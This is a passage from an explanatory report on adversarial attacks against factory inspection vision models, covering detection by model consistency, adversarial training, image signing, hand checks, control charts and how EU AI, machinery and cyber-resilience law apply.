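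Ghosh and colleagues tested only FGSM. They acknowledge that sophisticated attacks could still succeed, and propose testing Carlini and Wagner's attack next. In the chemical-plant tests, a network trained on FGSM at one fixed size was still vulnerable at half that size. The filter is vulnerable to attacks that imitate the features of real pictures. Tramèr and colleagues got past many detectors by choosing a real picture of another class and adjusting the attacked picture until its internal features matched. An isolation forest that receives only those features would treat the two pictures alike. Carlini and Wagner tested a detector built on a similar idea on CIFAR-10, and it rated 80% of their adversarial examples as more typical than the originals.

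### Asking two models

A perturbation that fools one model may affect another differently, so a system can compare their answers. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, tested this for the chipmaker Qualcomm on road scenes. One model draws boxes around objects and the other traces their outlines. Two detections match if they have the same label and overlap by at least half. The consistency score simplifies to

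C = 2n / (N₁ + N₂)

where n is the number of matches, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of objects that the two models report. If one model finds ten objects, the other finds eight and seven match, C is 14/18, or 0.78. If an attack makes the first model report 40 objects, of which five match, C falls to 10/48, or 0.21. A score below a chosen threshold raises an alarm.

Chen and colleagues tested 30 pairs of models on 1,000 photographs attacked with 40 steps of PGD at ε = 16/255. Every pair had an AUROC above 0.85, and the best reached 0.999. The best pairs were similar models, which is surprising because attacks transfer easily between similar models. The attack caused errors in both models in these pairs, but it made them report different false objects.

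A further test used an adaptive attack, which fooled both models and pushed their outputs towards agreement. For one pair of models, the average score was 0.91 on clean photographs and at most 0.1 when the attack targeted one model. The adaptive attack raised it to 0.52. The detector's AUROC was still 0.95, a good result against an informed attacker. But if the scores for clean and attacked photographs follow two bell curves of equal width, a plant that accepts a false-alarm rate of 1% would catch only half the attacks.

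Inspection is also a harder case than a street full of cars. Most good parts have no defects, so both models report nothing and C becomes 0/0, which the plant would have to count as agreement. An attacker who hides a part's only scratch from both models would then achieve perfect agreement, and similar models would make this easier. Chen and colleagues did not test an attack that removes a single object, so a plant that tries this method should test such an attack, probably with two models of very different design.

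### Welds, noise and adversarial examples

In *Improving Robustness of Defect Detection models using Adversarial-based Data Augmentation*, García, García and colleagues (2025) added adversarial examples to the training data of a YOLOv8 detector. Their 5,000 photographs show defective laser welds on common rails, the pipes that supply fuel to an engine's injectors. They altered photographs step by step until the detector no longer found the defect, added random noise, and retrained the detector on both the original and altered images.

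The table gives the detector's mAP@0.5, where 1 is perfect. The detector had also trained on flipped and rotated images, and the researchers tested it on artificial versions of the ordinary disturbances at five levels of severity.

| Training | Clean images | Mildest disturbance | Middle | Strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and rotations only | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| With adversarial examples | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
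| With adversarial examples and noise | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.37 |

García and colleagues found a small gain in resistance to ordinary disturbances, but they never tested whether the retrained detector resists attacks better. The adversarial examples may not have contributed to the gain, because they made almost no difference without noise, and García and colleagues did not test noise alone. With about 750 test images, a difference of 0.02 could also be due to chance.

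Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but here accuracy rose, probably because the training was much milder. The researchers computed the perturbations on the first model and added them to the training data once, so the retrained detector was never trained against new attacks on its own weights. A manufacturer might reasonably use the method to cope with dust and bad lighting, but shouldn't rely on it for security.

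### Fitting a defence into a production line

*ISP-AD* (2025), a dataset paper on industrial anomaly detection, lists cycle time and adaptability to different products among the requirements for an inspection method. Defences make both requirements harder to meet. The table assumes that classifying one picture takes 2 milliseconds unless researchers measured the time.

| Defence | Time per picture | Work at each product change |
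|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with ten PGD steps | No extra time | About 11 times the usual training |
| Randomised smoothing with 1,000 copies | About 2 seconds | Training on noisy pictures and choosing σ |
| DeSVig | About 2 ms extra | Training a new picture generator |
| SHIELD-PCB | Not reported | New attacked images, retraining and a new filter |
| Comparing two models | 50 ms for both | Drawing boxes and outlines, then training two models |

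A line that inspects ten parts a second has 100 milliseconds for each. The two-model check fits within that limit if the plant's computer is as fast as the one in the study. Chen and colleagues also tried RobustDet, which rebuilds a detector to resist attacks. It took about 91 milliseconds, which barely fits, and reduced the detector's clean mAP from 0.302 to 0.198. Smoothing with 1,000 copies takes too long unless the computer processes many copies at once. Smoothing with 50 copies would fit, but the largest possible certificate at σ = 0.25 would be 0.28. A plant could instead certify stored photographs overnight, before the parts leave the warehouse.

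Eleven hours of training fits into one night, so it matters less for a product that runs for years than for a line whose products change every week. Labelled images are scarcer than training time. *Rough Path Signature-Guided Geometry Augmentation for Few-Shot Industrial Surface Defect Detection* (2026) points out that a line changeover often leaves only a handful of labelled examples before inspection has to start. Adversarial training on so few defects would probably teach the model to resist attacks on those images and little else. Each retrained model also has to be attacked again to check that it is still robust.

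The cost of false alarms is easier to estimate. At the imaginary factory, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would flag 192 untouched photographs a week. Checking those parts by hand at 50p each would cost about £5,000 a year, and scrapping them at £5 each would cost about £50,000. The expected loss from a recall in the previous section was £11,400 a year, so hand checks would cost nearly half as much and scrapping more than four times as much. At a false-alarm rate of 40%, which two of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner tested needed on CIFAR-10, people would have to check 7,680 parts a week.

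Lost accuracy costs money in the same way. If adversarial training raised the share of good parts rejected from 1% to 2%, the factory would reject about 190 more good parts each week. An 8-point loss of accuracy, as in the benchmarks, would mean about 1,500 extra errors a week. Any missed defects among those errors would cost far more than the rejected good parts.

The hand checks can help reveal an attack. In the attack that let through 131 extra defective parts a week, a detector that caught 70% of the altered photographs would add 92 alarms to the usual 192. The weekly count would typically vary by only about 14 by chance, so the increase would be noticeable. The person checking the flagged parts would also find visible scratches on parts that the model had labelled good.

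## What can the plant and the law do around the model?

A plant can block or expose many attacks without changing the model, though no single measure covers every entry point. Signing images stops tampering between the camera and the model. Staff can also send a few known bad parts down the line each week, which would soon show if the model had stopped detecting defects. EU law will require some industrial models to resist adversarial examples, mostly from August 2028, but ordinary quality inspection will probably be exempt.

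| Measure | What it stops or exposes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed images and readings | Changes on the cable, on the network or in stored files | Altered parts, lamps and lenses; an intruder inside the camera or the inference server |
| Separated networks | An intruder in the office network who wants to reach cameras or controllers | Anyone already on the production network, or able to touch the part |
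| Limited access to model files and scores | White-box attacks, and searches that need scores | Surrogate models, and attacks practised on a purchased copy |
| A second measurement by another physical principle | Most attacks on a single camera or sensor | Defects that only a camera can see; an intruder who controls both channels |
| Known bad parts | Altered lamps and lenses, universal perturbations, poisoned models | Patterns on a supplier's own parts; an intruder who leaves the test parts alone |
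| Random hand checks | Any attack that lets visible defects through | Attacks that cause very few errors |
| Control charts on rejects | Large, sudden changes in either direction | Small or gradual changes |

### Signing the picture

A camera that holds a secret key can sign each picture it takes. It reduces the picture to a short fingerprint and computes a signature from the fingerprint and the key. The inference server then checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing any pixel, even by one brightness step, changes the fingerprint and makes the check fail, so a small perturbation is no better for the attacker than a large one.

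The signature also has to cover the time and a sequence number. Otherwise an intruder could replay an old signed picture of a good part, much as attackers replayed normal readings in the water-plant experiments.

A valid signature proves only that the camera produced the picture. If a supplier has printed a pattern on the part, or someone has scratched the lens, the camera still signs the misleading picture. An intruder who controls the camera's software can make it sign anything, and an intruder on the inference server can turn off the signature check. Those are two of the three break-ins the researchers assumed for the Philips logo station, so signatures alone would not have protected it.

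### Why old equipment makes this hard

The serial version of Modbus, a protocol from 1979 that many plants still use, can't detect deliberate changes to sensor readings. A reply with one reading is seven bytes long, including a two-byte checksum. The checksum catches accidental errors, but anyone who changes the reading can compute a new one. The message has no field for a signature, and a common type of signature takes up 64 bytes. With that signature added, the reply would take 74 milliseconds instead of 7 on a line that carries 960 bytes a second.

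Many instruments send a current of between 4 and 20 milliamps, which the PLC converts into a reading, so there is no digital data to sign until the signal reaches the PLC.

Replacing this equipment is slow because controllers often run for decades and the plant may have to stop production to change them. A cheaper option is to put a small gateway next to the old controller to sign its readings, so that only the short cable between them is unprotected. Newer protocols such as OPC UA support signed messages. But someone then has to issue and renew the keys, and an expired certificate can also stop production.

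### Networks and model files

The usual reference for separating networks is IEC 62443, an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems. Under these standards, operators group equipment with similar security needs into zones and control every connection between them. A camera, its inference server and the reject arm might form one zone, and the archive of photographs another. The standards also define four security levels, from protection against accidental misuse to protection against well-funded specialists. They cover control equipment in general, so operators have to work out what each level means for a learned model.

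The US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, give more specific advice in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). They recommend pushing data out of the production network to the AI system, ideally over a one-way link, so that the AI system doesn't need permanent access to that network. This works for a predictive maintenance model that only advises staff, but not for an inspection model that has to send its result back to the reject arm in time. A one-way link also doesn't stop falsified readings from reaching the model.

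CISA warns that collecting operating data in one place helps attackers plan more targeted damage. An attacker could also train a surrogate model on that data, so it needs as much protection as the model file. Hiding the model's scores would stop Square Attack on the plant's own system, because the attack relies on those scores.

### Measuring something else

A pattern that fools a camera has no effect on a weighing scale or on an eddy-current probe, which detects cracks in metal by how they disturb an electric current. At the imaginary factory, an attack that cut the model's catch rate to 30% let 135 defective parts through each week. If a probe independently caught 90% of defective parts, 13 would pass both tests. If it also rejected 1% of good parts, workers would have to check about 190 more parts by hand each week, at a cost of roughly £95.

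The second instrument has to detect the same defect. A scratch barely changes a shaver part's weight, so a scale would miss it. The instrument's readings also need to reach the decision by a separate route, because an intruder who controls one PLC can falsify every reading that passes through it.

CISA advises training staff to check a model's output against other sensors and their own senses. Where people work near machinery, human judgement is too slow to prevent injuries. A laser scanner or light curtain that stops the machine independently of the camera would protect workers even if a pattern on someone's clothing fooled the model.

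### How many parts to check by hand

If a share q of accepted parts is defective, a random check of n parts finds at least one defective part with probability

P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 0.7%, as in the attack on the imaginary factory, this gives a 50% chance for a check of 100 parts, as mentioned earlier, and about 94% for a check of 400. These figures assume that inspectors never miss a defect. If they miss a quarter of defects, the chances fall to 41% and 88%.

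A more patient attacker is much harder to catch this way. If only 0.1% of accepted parts are defective, the plant has a 33% chance of finding one by checking 400 parts, and would have to check about 3,000 to have a 95% chance.

Checking 100 parts a week at 50p each costs £2,600 a year and would reveal the larger attack after about two weeks on average. The recall would then cost around £1.9 million instead of the £11.4 million for twelve weeks. If the chance of an attack is one in a thousand each year, the check saves about £9,500 a year in expected recall costs. Checking 400 parts a week costs £10,400 a year and shortens the average wait to about one week, which saves only about £900 more. The risk of attack alone hardly justifies the larger check, although both would also catch a model that had gone wrong without an attack.

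A cheaper test is to mix known bad parts into production. Suppose workers add five each week, and the plant investigates if the model accepts two or more of them. If the catch rate has fallen to 30%, the plant would investigate in 97% of weeks. At the normal catch rate of 98%, it would investigate in only 0.4%. But the test parts would not carry a dishonest supplier's pattern, and an intruder who knew the test times could suspend the attack. Random checks of accepted parts, chosen after the model has classified them, cover both cases.

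### Watching the reject rate

A control chart plots a count over time and raises an alarm when the count is too far from its average, usually more than three standard deviations. The imaginary factory normally rejects about 380 parts a week. If its true defect rate is constant, the alarm limits are about 320 and 440. Both attacks in the earlier example, with 250 and 5,900 rejects a week, would set off the alarm.

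An attack that lowered the catch rate only to 80% would leave 344 rejects a week, inside the limits, and let through about 35 extra defective parts. A cumulative chart, which adds up small deviations, would typically detect this after about four weeks. But if drift in the true defect rate made the weekly count vary twice as much, the limits would widen to about 260 and 500, and even the larger attack would push the count only just outside them.

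CISA suggests the same technique for predictive maintenance, with an alarm for unusual predictions. That should catch a perturbation that suddenly makes healthy engines look worn out, but it could miss a slow shift. The guide also recommends deciding in advance when to fall back on ordinary automation or manual work. Before switching to manual inspection, the plant would have to weigh the effects of the attack against the defects that human inspectors miss.

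### Is anyone doing this?

Little public evidence exists on how many plants have adopted these measures for their AI systems. CISA's voluntary guide is written for operators of critical infrastructure and uses a fictional generator to illustrate a purchasing decision. It mentions adversarial inputs only briefly, as something to include in threat assessments, and notes that current AI standards mostly suit office IT. Many plants probably already separate their networks and audit their products, but for reasons unrelated to adversarial examples.

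A manufacturer could use the terms in NIST's taxonomy to specify in a contract which attacks a vendor must test. This would be more useful than a promise that the model is "secure". The taxonomy's March 2025 edition is still current, but it is not a checklist for factories.

### When does EU law apply?

The EU's AI Act places its strictest technical duties on "high-risk" systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their outputs. Their protection must include, "where appropriate", measures against adversarial examples and data poisoning. Vendors must declare the system's accuracy, but the article sets no minimum for accuracy under attack. It allows backup and fail-safe systems as a way to achieve robustness. Nolte and colleagues, in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence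 Act*, found shortcomings in these provisions and legal challenges in putting them into practice.

Most factory models can be classified as high-risk only if they meet two conditions explained in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The model must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself. That product must also require assessment by an outside body.

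A model is a safety component if its purpose is to protect people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, excludes models used only for quality control unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. The table applies these rules to some typical models. Its answers are probable readings, and a "yes" means only that the model meets the first condition.

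| Model | Safety component? |
|---|---|
| A camera model that stops a press when someone comes near | Yes |
| A model that warns when a worn part could break and injure someone | Yes |
| A model that inspects printed logos | No |
| A model that inspects brake parts for cars | Unclear |

The brake inspection model is hard to classify because a crack it misses could kill someone, but the model stays in the factory when the brake leaves. The European Commission's draft treats a safety component as part of the regulated product, which suggests that the model is not a safety component of the car. The Omnibus's exception for dangerous failures could support the view that it is.

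The draft counts wrong outputs as failures and accepts that outside influences can cause them, so an adversarial example would probably qualify. It does not count purely financial loss as danger, so an attack that only stops a production line is left out. A learned anomaly detector that protects a machine from intruders could be a safety component if its failure would endanger people, but a detector used solely for cybersecurity in critical infrastructure, such as a waterworks, is excluded.

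The Commission published this draft in May 2026, before the Omnibus became law. It has said it will adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

### Three laws and five dates

The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, and the AI requirements for machinery will now be part of the Machinery Regulation, which covers industrial robots and presses. The European Parliament and Council told the Commission to add these requirements through further legislation that must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a machine maker should therefore not need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

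| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including safety components in water and energy supply |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for safety components of regulated products, and the matching rules for machinery |

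The Machinery Regulation brings some protection against attacks on machinery sooner. Its text on EUR-Lex requires control systems to withstand, where appropriate, "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. Makers must also protect safety-critical software and data from deliberate corruption, and machines must record evidence of tampering with their software. A printed patch that hides a worker from a robot's camera could well count as a foreseeable malicious attempt, even though it doesn't tamper with software.

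The Cyber Resilience Act applies more widely to ordinary inspection systems because it covers hardware and software that connect to another device or a network, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*. It can therefore cover a networked inspection camera even if the camera's model is not high-risk. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. It is unclear whether a universal perturbation that works on every copy of a vendor's model would count as a vulnerability.

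Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system that meets certain conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. How much a vendor must do about adversarial examples may therefore depend on how strictly assessors apply the Cyber Resilience Act.

Older systems will be exempt from many of these duties for years. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, products sold before 11 December 2027 are generally subject only to the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties, unless someone substantially modifies them later. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems already in use before its duties begin, unless their design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council extended this exemption to new units of the same model, so a vendor could keep selling an unchanged design after August 2028. Factories often retrain inspection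 models when a product changes, and the Omnibus does not settle whether retraining alone is a significant change.
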